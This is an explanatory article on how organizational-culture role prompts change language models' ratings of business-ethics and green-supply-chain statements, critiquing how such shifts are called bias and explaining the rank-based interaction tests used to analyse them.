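# How organizational culture prompts change language model answers, and what this means for assessing bias

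## What is an organizational culture prompt, and what counts as bias here?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently depending on the text around it. An organizational culture prompt asks a model to answer from within an organization and describes that organization's shared values. For example, a researcher can ask a model how far it agrees that "Social responsibility and profitability can be compatible", first as an employee of a family-like company that prizes trust and teamwork, then as an employee of a competitive company that prizes results. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, and agreement was highest under the family-like prompt and lowest under the competitive one. Newer models have since replaced all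 five, but with any model we would still need to ask what exactly changed between the two prompts and whether "bias" is the right word for the result.

### From a question to a number

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and then, in normal use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely pieces. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence about a model.

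For this reason Ontrup and colleagues gave each questionnaire to each model 100 times. How much the answers varied depended on the model and the question. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, rated the statement "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters" with no role assigned, its ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3 gave the compatibility of responsibility and profit the same rating all 100 times.

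The ratings come from a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers running from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which researchers number from one end to the other. The ethics questionnaire had nine steps, with "Neutral" at 5 and "Agree" at 8, and the questionnaire on green supply chains had seven. The researchers told the models to pick one of the listed options without giving reasoning or disclaimers, and even to avoid words such as "however" and "unfortunately". This produced usable numbers but removed the qualifications a chatbot would often attach to such an answer. A high score means agreement with a particular statement, so it indicates less support for social responsibility on the stockholder item and more on the compatibility item. The numbers record only the order of the answers, so the step from "Neutral" to "Slightly Agree" may not be as large as the step from "Agree" to "Strongly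 Agree".

The experimenter also controls what comes before the question. Chat models distinguish a user prompt, which holds the current request, from a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation and takes precedence. In an example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt asks for healthy recipes, so when the user asks what to cook, the model suggests healthy ones. The paper also describes how system prompts are layered. The model's developer writes one, the company that builds a product on the model adds another, and the user usually sees neither.

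A role prompt tells the model who to answer as, such as an employee of a certain company. Developers recommend role prompts for ordinary work. For example, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, advises programmers in *Prompting best practices* to set a role in the system prompt to focus the model's behavior and tone, and adds that a single sentence is enough to make a difference. Neumann and colleagues distinguish role prompts ("You are a concerned mother") from audience prompts ("The user is a concerned mother"), which describe the user. The culture prompts discussed here are role prompts.

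Companies have a practical reason to write similar prompts outside experiments. So (2026) points out in *The Profit Alignment Problem* that a firm that builds a language model into its work will naturally put its own objectives into the system prompt, and that a manufacturer might well tell its assistant to maximize profitability.

### The Competing Values Framework

Ontrup and colleagues adopt a definition from work psychology, in which organizational culture consists of the "shared values and basic assumptions" that explain what an organization does and what it pays attention to. To turn this broad idea into a few prompts, they used the Competing Values Framework, which sorts cultures into four types.

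The framework was originally developed to study organizational effectiveness rather than culture. In the late 1970s researchers could not agree on what made an organization effective, and some wanted to drop the concept altogether. Robert Quinn and John Rohrbaugh asked theorists to judge how similar various criteria of effectiveness were, such as productivity and efficiency, or productivity and the value of human resources, according to Arsenault and Faerman (2014) in *Embracing Paradox in Management*. A statistical technique, multidimensional scaling, then converted these judgments into a map on which similar criteria lie close together. Two of the map's axes became the framework's two contrasts, flexibility against stability and internal against external focus. Diagrams of the framework usually omit a third axis, means against ends. The abstract of Quinn and Rohrbaugh's 1983 paper, *A Spatial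 Model of Effectiveness Criteria*, states that the framework comes from ordering the criteria that researchers use, not from observing actual organizations.

Quinn later recast the map's four quadrants as types of culture. For each type, the table lists the values from Ontrup and colleagues' prompts and the examples from *Corporate Cultures*, a textbook chapter from Thomas Edison State University (TESU).

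| Culture type | Position on the two contrasts | Values listed in the prompt | Textbook example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan | Flexibility, internal focus | Cooperation, involvement, teamwork, trust, care for employees | Tom's of Maine |
| Adhocracy | Flexibility, external focus | Innovation, empowerment, autonomy, risk-taking, creativity | Google, Facebook |
| Market | Stability, external focus | Achievement, performance, work pressure, recognition, goal orientation | Oracle under Larry Ellison |
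| Hierarchy | Stability, internal focus | Structure, role clarity, ethical aspects, safety, control | U.S. Postal Service |

Authors use different names for the culture types. Quinn at first called the market type the "firm". *Organizational culture and the usage of Industry 4.0 technologies* (Wiese, Lehmann and Beckmann, 2024), a study of Swiss businesses, uses the names group, developmental, rational and hierarchical for what others call clan, adhocracy, market and hierarchy.

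Real organizations mix the types. The framework's standard questionnaire allows for this by having staff divide 100 points among four descriptions, such as a personal place "like an extended family" or a very results-oriented one, according to how well each fits (*The influence of organization*, 2019). *About the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument (OCAI)*, on the questionnaire's own site, OCAI Online, states that every organization has its own mix. The textbook's example is Amazon, which is an adhocracy in its expansion into new businesses and a hierarchy in its control over lower-level employees. Arsenault and Faerman argue that the opposites on the map reflect how researchers think, and that an organization can pursue both at once.

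The evidence only partly supports the diagram's account of how the types relate to one another. *Organizational culture and organizational effectiveness* (Hartnell, Ou and Kinicki, 2011) pooled 84 studies and found that clan, adhocracy and market cultures were each associated with better results of some kind, but it found no support for parts of the framework's proposed internal structure. The framework can still be useful for writing prompts, but a prompt built on a single type describes an extreme case, and the answers it produces do not show how a model would answer for a company whose staff divide their points evenly among the types.

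### How the framework becomes a prompt

Each of the four prompts has the same three parts: a role, a description of the organization, and an instruction. The clan prompt begins with the role, "You are an employee of an organization with a Clan culture." The description then places the organization on the two contrasts (internal focus, flexibility) and likens its structure to a family built on cooperation, trust and commitment. The final instruction is that responses "should reflect a culture that values" the five things in the table. The market prompt changes only the culture's name in the role sentence. Its description gives an external focus and stability, and a "results-driven, competitive atmosphere" concerned with goals, productivity and market share. Its instruction has the same form but lists different values.

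Changing "clan" to "market" therefore changes several things at once. The two types are at opposite corners of the framework and differ in both focus and flexibility, so we can't tell from a difference in the answers which of the two mattered. Comparing clan with adhocracy would come closer to isolating focus, and comparing clan with hierarchy would come closer to isolating flexibility, though the descriptions and value lists would still change too. The label itself may also affect the answers. "Clan culture" is a term from management textbooks, and a model trained on such textbooks could be drawing on their accounts of clan culture as well as on the description in the prompt.

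The wording also matches the questions unevenly. Only the hierarchy prompt lists "ethical aspects" among the values that answers should reflect, and the questionnaire is about ethics. The market prompt lists "work pressure", a phrase a competitive company would be unlikely to use to describe itself. The researchers drew partly on the vocabulary of Voss and Ryseff (2022) for the descriptions. Their report for the research institute RAND, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, matched the language of official documents to culture types. Voss and Ryseff used five types, the fifth being a sense of duty, but the prompts use only the framework's four.

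Ontrup and colleagues state that they put the instructions on answer format in the system prompt, but they do not say whether the culture text went there too. This matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because placement can affect a model's answers. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user prompt, and the models' descriptions of social groups were more biased when the information was in the system prompt.

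### Two meanings of bias

Ontrup and colleagues take their definition of bias from the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara. It covers systematic distortions that result in "favoring certain groups or ideas". Researchers measure these two kinds of favoring in quite different ways. Favoring an idea is a leaning, a systematic tendency towards one view or value, as when a model keeps endorsing environmental cooperation with suppliers. The culture-prompt experiment is about leanings of this kind. Favoring a group produces a group gap, which means that a model treats people differently when they differ only in a trait such as race or gender. Neumann and colleagues studied group gaps, using 50 demographic descriptors to examine how warmly models described each group and how they ranked groups when allocating resources.

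A gap between groups has a natural zero, which is equal treatment. If two applications are identical except for a name that suggests a man or a woman, equal treatment means the same score for both, and any consistent difference is the gap. Measuring it does not require knowing what score the application deserved. A gap is not always wrong, however. Career advice may reasonably take account of a person's age, so a difference there could reflect either useful help or a stereotype.

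A leaning does not come with a standard to compare it against. Suppose a model's average rating for "Social responsibility and profitability can be compatible" is 8 out of 9. The midpoint of the scale, 5, is labeled "Neutral," but many informed people accept the claim, so there is no reason to assume that 5 is the unbiased answer. Anyone who calls the 8 a bias has to specify the standard it departs from.

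One possible standard for judging bias is how people answer the same questions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to four models and compared the answers with those of real respondents from the matching countries. Mentioning a country often moved a model's answers substantially, but not always towards what people in that country had said. Without the survey, the researchers could have reported only that the answers moved. Using human answers also means choosing whose answers to use. A questionnaire on business ethics could use managers, employees or the general public as its standard, and these groups may disagree. An answer can also match the majority view and still be wrong.

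A balanced position is another candidate. It can work for some political questions, because a model can set out the main views and decline to choose. It works poorly when the model must give a rating, and it is unclear what balance would mean for the claim that nothing matters except contented stockholders.

Researchers can also compare a model with itself, with and without some piece of context. In one such study, So added a paragraph about maximizing profit to otherwise identical system prompts and ran every combination of model, document and wording 50 times at temperature 0.7. The share of answers that let an ambiguous safety warning pass rose by 6.8 percentage points. This kind of measure does have a zero point, which is no change. It shows the effect of the added text but not where the model stood to begin with. It also doesn't settle whether a model that shifts as its prompt directs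 is biased or just following instructions.

Ontrup and colleagues mostly rely on the remaining option, comparing models with each other. They report a "pro-sustainability bias" in all five models and suggest that Claude's firm rejection of the stockholder statement may reflect a bias towards stakeholder capitalism, the view that firms have obligations to people other than their owners. They do not say what an unbiased rating would be. They use human data to check whether the items in each questionnaire are related to each other as they are in people's answers, but not whether people would give higher or lower ratings. Comparing models can show that two of them differ, and by how much on the scale, but not which one is biased. It also cannot detect a tendency that all five share, so the claim of a common pro-sustainability bias most needs an outside standard.

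## How did culture prompts change five models' answers on business ethics and green supply chains?

The culture experiment followed a study by the same four researchers. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) gave five models questionnaires about artificial intelligence and sustainability, 100 times each, without describing any company culture. The models' answers differed a good deal. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 on statements such as "AI and sustainability efforts can be mutually reinforcing", while LLaMA 3.3 averaged 5.52.

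In that study, unlike the later one, people answered the same questions as the models. The 105 participants, recruited through social media, rated AI's likely impact on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals at 4.57 out of 6 on average. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek were all within about 0.2 points of this, while LLaMA's ratings were more optimistic (5.01) and Mistral's less so (4.16). The participants may not represent the public, but their answers give a rough idea of which models were unusual.

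In the earlier study, each model also played a decision-maker dividing a budget of one million between a green supply chain and AI for advertising. All five gave more to the supply chain, from 541,000 (DeepSeek) to 727,500 (LLaMA). Bush and colleagues take this to confirm that the questionnaire patterns carry over to real applications. But when they asked the models whether AI or sustainability mattered more, DeepSeek's answers leaned furthest towards sustainability and LLaMA's were among the least favorable to it, even though DeepSeek gave the supply chain the least money and LLaMA the most. Most of the differences on that question were too small to be statistically significant, so it gives little support for predicting a model's budget from its questionnaire answers.

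The culture experiment reused a ban on explanations that the researchers had developed by trial and error in this first study. When they asked for a number only, models often added an explanation or gave a number outside the scale. When they asked for a label such as "Somewhat Agree" instead, models added disclaimers that began "As an AI, I cannot". The researchers then banned elaboration and apologies, and after that individual words. A model that would normally decline to take a side could no longer do so, and the six-point scale had no neutral option, unlike the later nine-point one.

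### The models and the questionnaires

Ontrup and colleagues collected data from five models in August 2025. The closed models, which their makers offer only as a service, were GPT-4o from OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The open models, which anyone can download, were LLaMA 3.3 70B from Meta, DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral.

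Mistral's results deserve less weight than the others. The earlier study used Mistral Large. The later paper names Mistral 7B but cites the announcement of Mistral Large, so it is unclear which model it used. If it was Mistral 7B, its answers may have depended on the order of the multiple-choice options. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environmental attitudes in language models, excluded Mistral 7B for this reason, and Ontrup and colleagues describe no check for it.

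The ethics questionnaire is the Perceived Role of Ethics and Social Responsibility (PRESOR). Singhapakdi, Vitell and colleagues developed it in *The perceived role of ethics and social responsibility* (1996) to measure how important marketers think ethics and social responsibility are. Its 13 statements fall into three groups: four about responsibility and profit, six about long-term gains and three about short-term gains. The models' answers within a group were too inconsistent with each other to average, so Ontrup and colleagues analyzed one statement from each group.

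The other questionnaire, Green Supply Chain Partnerships (GSCP), has four statements about suppliers and four about customers. The original statements describe what a company does, such as "we are working together to reduce environmental impact". A chatbot has no company to report on, so the researchers rewrote the statements to begin "It is important to work together". Few people would disagree with the new statements. Because they are about values rather than practice, survey results about what real companies do cannot show whether a model's rating is unusually high.

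Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times without a role. The researchers then added the four culture prompts. If they again used 100 runs per model for each culture, this stage produced 2,000 completed copies of each questionnaire. The paper does not give the temperature setting.

### Answers without a role

The table shows the models' average ratings when they were given no role. The first three columns use the nine-point scale, and the last two use the seven-point scale.

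| Model | Responsibility and profit can be compatible | Being ethical is the most important thing | If stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters | Working with suppliers | Working with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.02 | 7.33 | 2.69 | 6.73 | 6.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.86 | 6.82 | 1.81 | 6.98 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 6.96 | 5.68 | 5.44 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 8.83 | 9.00 | 7.43 | 5.85 | 5.77 |
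| Mistral 7B | 7.12 | 7.03 | 2.86 | 6.01 | 6.00 |

All five models agreed that responsibility and profit can be compatible, with averages from 7.12 to 8.83. This is a mild claim, since a person could accept it and still put profit first whenever the two conflict. All five also agreed that working with suppliers and customers on environmental impact is important. Claude almost always chose the highest option on the supply chain questionnaire.

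The five models differed on the stockholder statement. Claude's average answer was close to "Disagree", and GPT-4o's and Mistral's were between "Disagree" and "Somewhat Disagree". DeepSeek's average was almost exactly "Somewhat Agree", and LLaMA agreed more strongly. Ontrup and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and LLaMA, unlike Claude, may have a traditional shareholder-focused perspective.

The rest of the table makes this reading doubtful for DeepSeek and LLaMA. They also gave the two highest ratings to the statement that being ethical is the most important thing a firm can do, and LLaMA strongly agreed with it in all 100 runs. A person could hardly believe both that ethics always comes first and that nothing else matters once stockholders are unhappy. A simpler explanation is that both models tended to agree with whatever statement they received, which survey researchers call acquiescence.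 The rule against negative sentences may have encouraged this, although the other three models disagreed with the stockholder statement under the same rule. Acquiescence can't explain everything, because DeepSeek and LLaMA gave the lowest ratings on the supply chain questionnaire, though these were still on the agreeing side. The researchers could have tested for acquiescence by including a reversed version of each statement, for example that a firm has more important things to do than be ethical.

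The table also doesn't consistently show which model most favors sustainability. LLaMA and DeepSeek came first and second on the importance of ethics, but fourth and fifth on working with suppliers. Claude came last on the importance of ethics and first on working with suppliers. A company that used one of these questionnaires to choose a model could have made the opposite choice with the other.

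Most differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. Every pair differed significantly on the supply chain questionnaire, but Ontrup and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this, because each model's answers varied so little that even a small gap would be significant. The exceptions were all on the ethics questionnaire, where, for example, GPT-4o did not differ significantly from Mistral on the stockholder statement or from DeepSeek on compatibility.

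People's answers to the ethics questionnaire differed by nationality and gender in one study. In *An investigation of United States and Hong Kong business students’ perceptions*, Fitzpatrick and Cheng gave all 13 statements to 233 undergraduates. The American and Hong Kong students differed significantly on six statements, and the Americans gave more weight to social responsibility on five of those. Men and women also differed on six, and women gave social responsibility more weight on all of them.

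Fitzpatrick and Cheng also added two questions, which show how much answers depend on whether a statement mentions a cost. Asked to imagine they were managers, 81 percent of the students preferred a modest profit with strong ethics to a high profit with low ethics, but only 43 percent still preferred strong ethics when it meant making a loss. The compatibility and supply chain statements mention no cost, so the models' high ratings do not show what the models would recommend when sustainability is expensive.

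### Answers under the four cultures

Ontrup and colleagues report that the models' ratings changed substantially when they answered as employees of a company with a particular culture. The models rated the compatibility of responsibility and profit differently under clan culture than under market culture. A similar contrast appeared on the supply chain questionnaire, where they rated working with suppliers and customers as more important under clan than under market.

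The researchers suggest that a family-like perspective leads models to emphasize harmony between social and financial goals, while a competitive one leads them to treat sustainability as a possible limit on performance. This explanation fits the results, but the ratings can't confirm it because the models were not allowed to give reasons. A model could also produce the same pattern by matching words, since the clan prompt includes "cooperation" and the supply chain statements are about working together.

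The models did not all respond to the cultures in the same way. LLaMA's answers suggested that responsibility and profit are compatible only in a clan culture. Mistral's answers suggested that they are also compatible in an adhocracy culture, but not in hierarchy or market cultures. Without a role, LLaMA had agreed with the statement more strongly than any other model, including Mistral. This description implies that the order of the two reversed under the adhocracy prompt, where Mistral agreed and LLaMA did not.

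Mistral's answers here separated the flexible cultures from the stable ones. On the supply chain questionnaire, LLaMA's answers followed the framework's other contrast. Its ratings were high for the internally focused clan and hierarchy cultures and substantially lower for the externally focused adhocracy and market cultures. This is strange, because suppliers and customers are outside the company, and an externally focused company would presumably care more about working with them. LLaMA may have associated the external cultures with competition and risk instead.

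LLaMA's low ratings under adhocracy also differ from findings about real companies. Ontrup and colleagues cite research linking clan and adhocracy cultures to environmental innovation and greener supply chains, and say their results agree with it. The clan results do, but the adhocracy results agree only for some models.

### What the statistical tests found

For each measure, the researchers tested whether ratings differed between cultures, whether they differed between models, and whether the effect of culture depended on the model (an interaction). All the results were significant (p < 0.0001). The table gives the reported test statistics. A larger value means stronger evidence that there is some difference, but it does not show how big the difference is, because it also grows with the number of runs.

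| Measure | Culture | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and profit can be compatible | 12,416.83 | 307.15 | 328.49 |
| Being ethical is the most important thing | 6,794.05 | 866.88 | 200.19 |
| If stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters | 3,450.39 | 357.69 | 357.69 |
| Working with suppliers | 3,485.26 | 277.23 | 1,085.31 |
| Working with customers | 7,960.54 | 401.20 | 356.05 |

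The row for the stockholder statement gives the same number for the model test and the interaction test. The model test compares five models, while the interaction test compares how those models respond to four cultures, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their results matched to two decimal places. Most likely someone copied one number into the wrong place, which would mean the paper is missing one of the two results. The missing result may well be significant, since all the others are, but the paper does not establish that.

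A significant interaction means that at least one model responded to the cultures differently from another, but it doesn't show which model or which culture. Ontrup and colleagues report no follow-up tests to identify them, so their claims about LLaMA and Mistral under particular cultures describe only the averages in the charts.

### Did market culture make ethics more important?

According to the paper's discussion, agreement that being ethical and socially responsible should be a priority was much higher under the market prompt than under the other culture prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, and Ontrup and colleagues call it "counterintuitive". They suggest that models answering from a performance-focused perspective may treat ethical behavior as a means to competitive success.

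There is good reason to doubt that the models saw ethics as a route to competitive success. If they had, they should also have agreed that responsibility and profit are compatible, but agreement with that statement was lowest under the market prompt. The paper explains that result in nearly the opposite way, suggesting that models may have seen sustainability as a constraint on performance.

The result is stranger given the wording of the prompts. Only the hierarchy prompt mentions ethics, so we would expect it to be the one most likely to raise the importance of ethics. The paper instead reports high ratings under the market prompt and much lower ones under the others. Without a role, all five models had rated the importance of ethics at about 7 or above, so the prompts about teamwork, innovation and rules would all have had to lower their ratings considerably.

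The described pattern would fit the stockholder statement much better. A model might well agree under a market prompt that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy, and might disagree under the other three prompts. The discussion presents the result as covering both the long-term and short-term items, but then describes only the importance of ethics. The authors may therefore have swapped the two statements, either in the text or when they labeled the data.

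A swap in the text alone would be a minor error, and the correct conclusion would be that market prompts increased support for putting stockholders first, as most readers would have predicted. A swap in the data would be more serious, because each statement's test results would be in the other's row. The researchers have put their data and scripts online, so anyone can check by calculating the average for each culture. Until someone does, it would be unwise to cite this experiment as evidence that competitive companies get more ethical answers from language models.

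### Did culture amplify bias?

Ontrup and colleagues call organizational culture a "bias amplifier". The term could mean that the culture prompts strengthened the models' existing leanings or widened the differences between models.

Without a role, the models leaned towards agreement on compatibility. Three of the four prompts weakened LLaMA's leaning, from strong agreement to something the authors no longer describe as agreement. The compatibility results therefore do not support the idea that existing leanings became stronger.

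The authors have a better case that the models differed more from one another under the culture prompts. They describe these ratings as more varied than the "fairly uniform" ratings without a role. But the ratings without a role were uniform only on some measures. The highest and lowest models were 1.30 points apart on the importance of working with suppliers and 5.62 points apart on the stockholder statement. The largest possible gap on the stockholder scale is 8, so there was little room for the culture prompts to increase it.

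The significance tests do not settle the matter either, because a claim about amplification requires comparing answers given under a culture prompt with answers given without a role. The paper describes tests that compare four cultures with each other, and it does not mention the no-role answers as a fifth condition. A significant effect of culture would then show that, for example, clan and market answers differ, but not whether either differs from the no-role answers.

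High ratings also make the results harder to interpret. Claude's average rating for working with suppliers was 6.98 out of 7 without a role, so a culture prompt could lower it but could hardly raise it. When several models start near the top of a scale, almost any prompt that lowers their ratings by different amounts will make them look more varied, even if the prompt has nothing to do with culture.

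A better test would include the answers without a role and a prompt that says only "You are an employee of an organization". Every culture prompt tells the model that it is an employee and describes a culture, so if the employee sentence alone lowered the ratings, the researchers would have credited culture with an effect that came from the role.

The authors write that a company with a strong market culture might receive different sustainability recommendations from Claude than from LLaMA, and that choosing a model therefore becomes a strategic decision. They also worry that a company might get back its own cultural biases instead of an objective assessment. The experiment makes both concerns plausible, since the effect of the prompts depended on the model. But it measured agreement with short statements, and the authors acknowledge that they did not study real decisions. An assistant that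 helps a company choose a supplier would normally see prices, emissions data and delivery times, which could matter far more than a description of the company's culture.

### Role prompts on newer models

The closest later experiment on newer models prompted them with job titles and political attitudes instead of company cultures. Kunkel and colleagues asked 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. The survey has two scales from 0 to 10, one for how people feel about environmental problems and one for how they think about them. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both scales, and only four scored lower on both. The claim that models lean pro-environmental now has the human comparison that the culture experiment lacked, though only for Germany and for different questions.

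The researchers then gave roles to three of the models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.1. All three scored higher on both scales when given the role of an employee of an environmental organization, and they tended to score lower when given the role of an economic liberal. The roles of chief financial officer and start-up employee had smaller effects but still often lowered the scores.

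These two business roles are the closest to the market and adhocracy prompts, but their effects look modest compared with the changes Ontrup and colleagues describe. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kunkel and colleagues wrote only "You are a" followed by the role, whereas the culture prompts also listed the values the answers should reflect. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison does not show that newer models are harder to influence.

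The three models differed in how far their answers moved. Kunkel and colleagues plotted each pair of scores as a point and measured the average distance between a model's answers with and without a professional role. Grok moved furthest (2.03 points), followed by Claude (1.68) and GPT-5.2 (1.28). When the user claimed the role instead ("I am a"), Claude moved furthest (1.93), followed by Grok (1.63) and GPT-5.2 (0.74). GPT-5.2 moved least both times, but whether Claude or Grok moved more depended on this small change in the prompt.

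These distances are less certain than they look, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 and reported no significance test for the differences between models. The distances also ignore direction, so a model that becomes much greener in one role can get the same score as a model that becomes much less green in another.

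## How are main effects and model-by-context interactions tested?

Researchers test every model with every culture prompt to find out whether a prompt changes one model's answers more than another's. Each combination of model and prompt is a cell, which contains repeated answers to the same question. The culture experiment had 20 cells, from five models and four cultures, but four cells are enough to show how the analysis works.

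### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models rate the statement that responsibility and profit can be compatible on a nine-point scale. The averages in this table are invented.

| | Clan prompt | Market prompt | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average for the culture | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |

The main effect of culture is the difference between the two culture averages, 7.5 - 5 = 2.5 points. The main effect of the model is the difference between B's average and A's, 6.5 - 6 = 0.5 points. The interaction is how much the effect of culture differs between the models. Switching from clan to market lowers A's rating by 8 - 4 = 4 points and B's by 7 - 6 = 1 point, so the interaction contrast is 4 - 1 = 3 points. It would be zero if both ratings had changed by the same amount.

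A second way to calculate the interaction also works for larger tables. Without an interaction, every cell would equal its model's average plus its culture's average minus the overall average. For model A under the clan prompt, this gives 6 + 7.5 - 6.25 = 7.25, and the actual rating is 0.75 higher. The other three cells also differ from their predicted values by 0.75, above or below. A table with five models and four cultures can depart from this pattern in (5 - 1) × (4 - 1) = 12 independent ways, and a single interaction test covers all of them.

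The model averages are misleading here because B has the higher average, but A agrees with the statement more under the clan prompt, by one point. B leads by two points under the market prompt. This is a crossover interaction, because the order of the models reverses. An interaction of the same size can also leave the order unchanged. If B had scored 9 and 8, the contrast would still be 3, but B would lead under both prompts. A researcher has to look at the individual cells as well as the contrast to detect a reversal.

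### Why researchers rank the answers

The classical way to analyze such a table is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares averages. It assumes that the steps of the scale are equally large and that answers vary about equally in every cell. The models' ratings probably satisfy neither assumption. Only the order of the labels is certain, so the choice of numbers can change the result. If all of A's answers under the clan prompt were "Agree" and the researcher numbered that label 10 instead of 8, the interaction contrast would rise from 3 to 5 although no answer had changed. The second assumption is doubtful because some models' answers varied much more than others'.

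Ontrup and colleagues therefore used rank tests from a software package called rankFD. Konietschke, Pauly and colleagues (2023), who describe the package in *rankFD*, argue that averages are not defined for ordered categories. They add that averages can mislead when many answers fall at the top or bottom of a scale, as Claude's did on the supply chain questionnaire.

A rank test sorts the answers from all cells together and replaces each with its position in the list, with tied answers sharing a position. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018) show in *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* that renumbering the labels doesn't change the ranks as long as the labels stay in the same order.

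The ranks lead to a measure called the relative effect. Draw one answer (X) at random from a cell, and another (Z) at random from a pool in which every cell has equal weight. The relative effect of the cell is

p = P(Z < X) + ½ P(Z = X),

the probability that the cell's answer is higher, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that answers in the cell tend to be neither higher nor lower than those in the pool.

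In the invented example, suppose all the answers within a cell are the same. An answer of 8 from model A under the clan prompt is higher than the answers in the other three cells and ties with those in its own, so its relative effect is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The other values are 0.125 for A under market, 0.625 for B under clan and 0.375 for B under market. The interaction contrast is (0.875 - 0.125) - (0.625 - 0.375) = 0.5, so the interaction remains. But both models now average 0.5, and B's half-point lead has disappeared because it depended on the distances between the numbers, which ranks don't preserve. Konietschke and colleagues warn that rank tests and ANOVA address different questions and can give different results.

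Comparing each cell with the pool provides a common standard, which comparing two cells at a time does not. Brunner and colleagues describe three specially numbered dice, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of 7/12. Pairwise comparisons therefore give no consistent ranking, but every die has a relative effect of 0.5 against a pool of all three.

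Giving each cell equal weight matters when some cells hold more answers than others, for example because the researchers discarded refusals. Older rank tests give larger cells more weight. Brunner and colleagues simulated a two-by-two experiment with true averages of 10, 9, 9 and 8, which contain no interaction. With 25 observations in every cell, a traditional rank test showed no significant interaction (p = 0.95). With 10, 20, 20 and 50 observations, the same test wrongly showed one (p = 0.0065). Adjusted ranks, called pseudo-ranks, solve this problem by weighting the cells equally. With these, the p-value for the unequal cells was 0.78. The rankFD package uses pseudo-ranks by default.

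### The ANOVA-type statistic

The hypothesis of no interaction has the same form as before, with relative effects in place of average ratings. Write p(i, j) for the relative effect of model i under culture j. The hypothesis is that, for every model and culture,

p(i, j) = (average for model i) + (average for culture j) - ½.

The ½ is the overall average, which is always the same for relative effects. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2016), in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs*, test this hypothesis with the ANOVA-type statistic

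Q = N × p′Tp / tr(TV).

- N is the total number of answers.
- p is the list of estimated relative effects, one for each cell, written as a column. p′ is the same list written as a row.
- T is a fixed matrix that removes the main effects and keeps only the interaction. As a result, p′Tp is the sum of the squared departures from the no-interaction pattern.
- V is a matrix estimating how much the relative effects would vary, separately and together, if the researchers repeated the experiment. It is scaled up by N.
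- tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. tr(TV) estimates how large the top of the fraction would be on average if there were no interaction.

Without an interaction, Q should therefore be around 1. In the invented example, each relative effect differs from the no-interaction pattern by 0.125, so p′Tp is 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625. With 100 answers per cell, N is 400 and the numerator is 25. If the answers varied a little within cells and tr(TV) was 0.1, Q would be 250. If the models answered more consistently and tr(TV) fell to 0.05, Q would double to 500 with the same relative effects. The very large values in the culture experiment may therefore be due as much to low variation in the answers as to the size of the shifts the prompts caused.

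The software calculates a p-value by comparing Q with an F distribution, which ordinary ANOVA also uses. Its shape depends on two numbers called degrees of freedom, which the software estimates from the data. The first is tr(TV)² / tr(TVTV) and equals 1 for a two-by-two interaction. The second grows with the number of answers.

Konietschke and colleagues apply the method to real ordered data from an experiment on mice. Researchers exposed each mouse to one of two gases at one of three concentrations, with 25 mice per combination, and scored the damage to the lining of the nose from 0 (no irritation) to 4 (irreversible damage). The relative effects at rising concentrations were 0.31, 0.39 and 0.69 for the first gas and 0.32, 0.53 and 0.76 for the second. The second gas's effects were higher by 0.01, 0.14 and 0.07, so the difference between the gases varied with concentration. But Q for the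 interaction was only 1.07 (p = 0.34), so chance could easily have produced this much variation.

The package also calculates an older measure, the Wald-type statistic, which is less reliable in small samples. In simulations with four groups of five observations and no real differences, Brunner and colleagues found that a Wald-type test gave a false positive 22 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent, while the ANOVA-type test did so 3.6 percent of the time. With 30 observations per group, the rates were 6.9 and 5.1 percent, so the choice of test should matter little for an experiment with 100 answers in each cell.

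The theory behind the test requires answers to vary at least somewhat within every cell. Language models sometimes give the same answer every time, as DeepSeek and LLaMA each did on one of the ethics statements when given no role. If answers were also constant in any cell under the culture prompts, the theory does not strictly apply.

### Which hypothesis does the software test?

The rankFD package can test two hypotheses of no interaction. The option H0p tests the hypothesis about relative effects given above. The option H0F tests a stricter hypothesis about entire distributions, which is that the share of answers at or below each point on the scale follows the no-interaction pattern.

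For example, suppose that models A and B both answer close to 5 under the clan prompt. Under the market prompt, B still answers close to 5, but half of A's answers are 1 and half are 9. All four relative effects are then about 0.5, so H0p holds. H0F does not hold, because the market prompt spread out A's answers but not B's. H0p is the better choice for testing whether a prompt raises or lowers one model's ratings more than another's. It also allows the spread to differ between cells when there is no effect, according to the package's manual page, R Documentation's *Rank-based tests for general factorial designs*.

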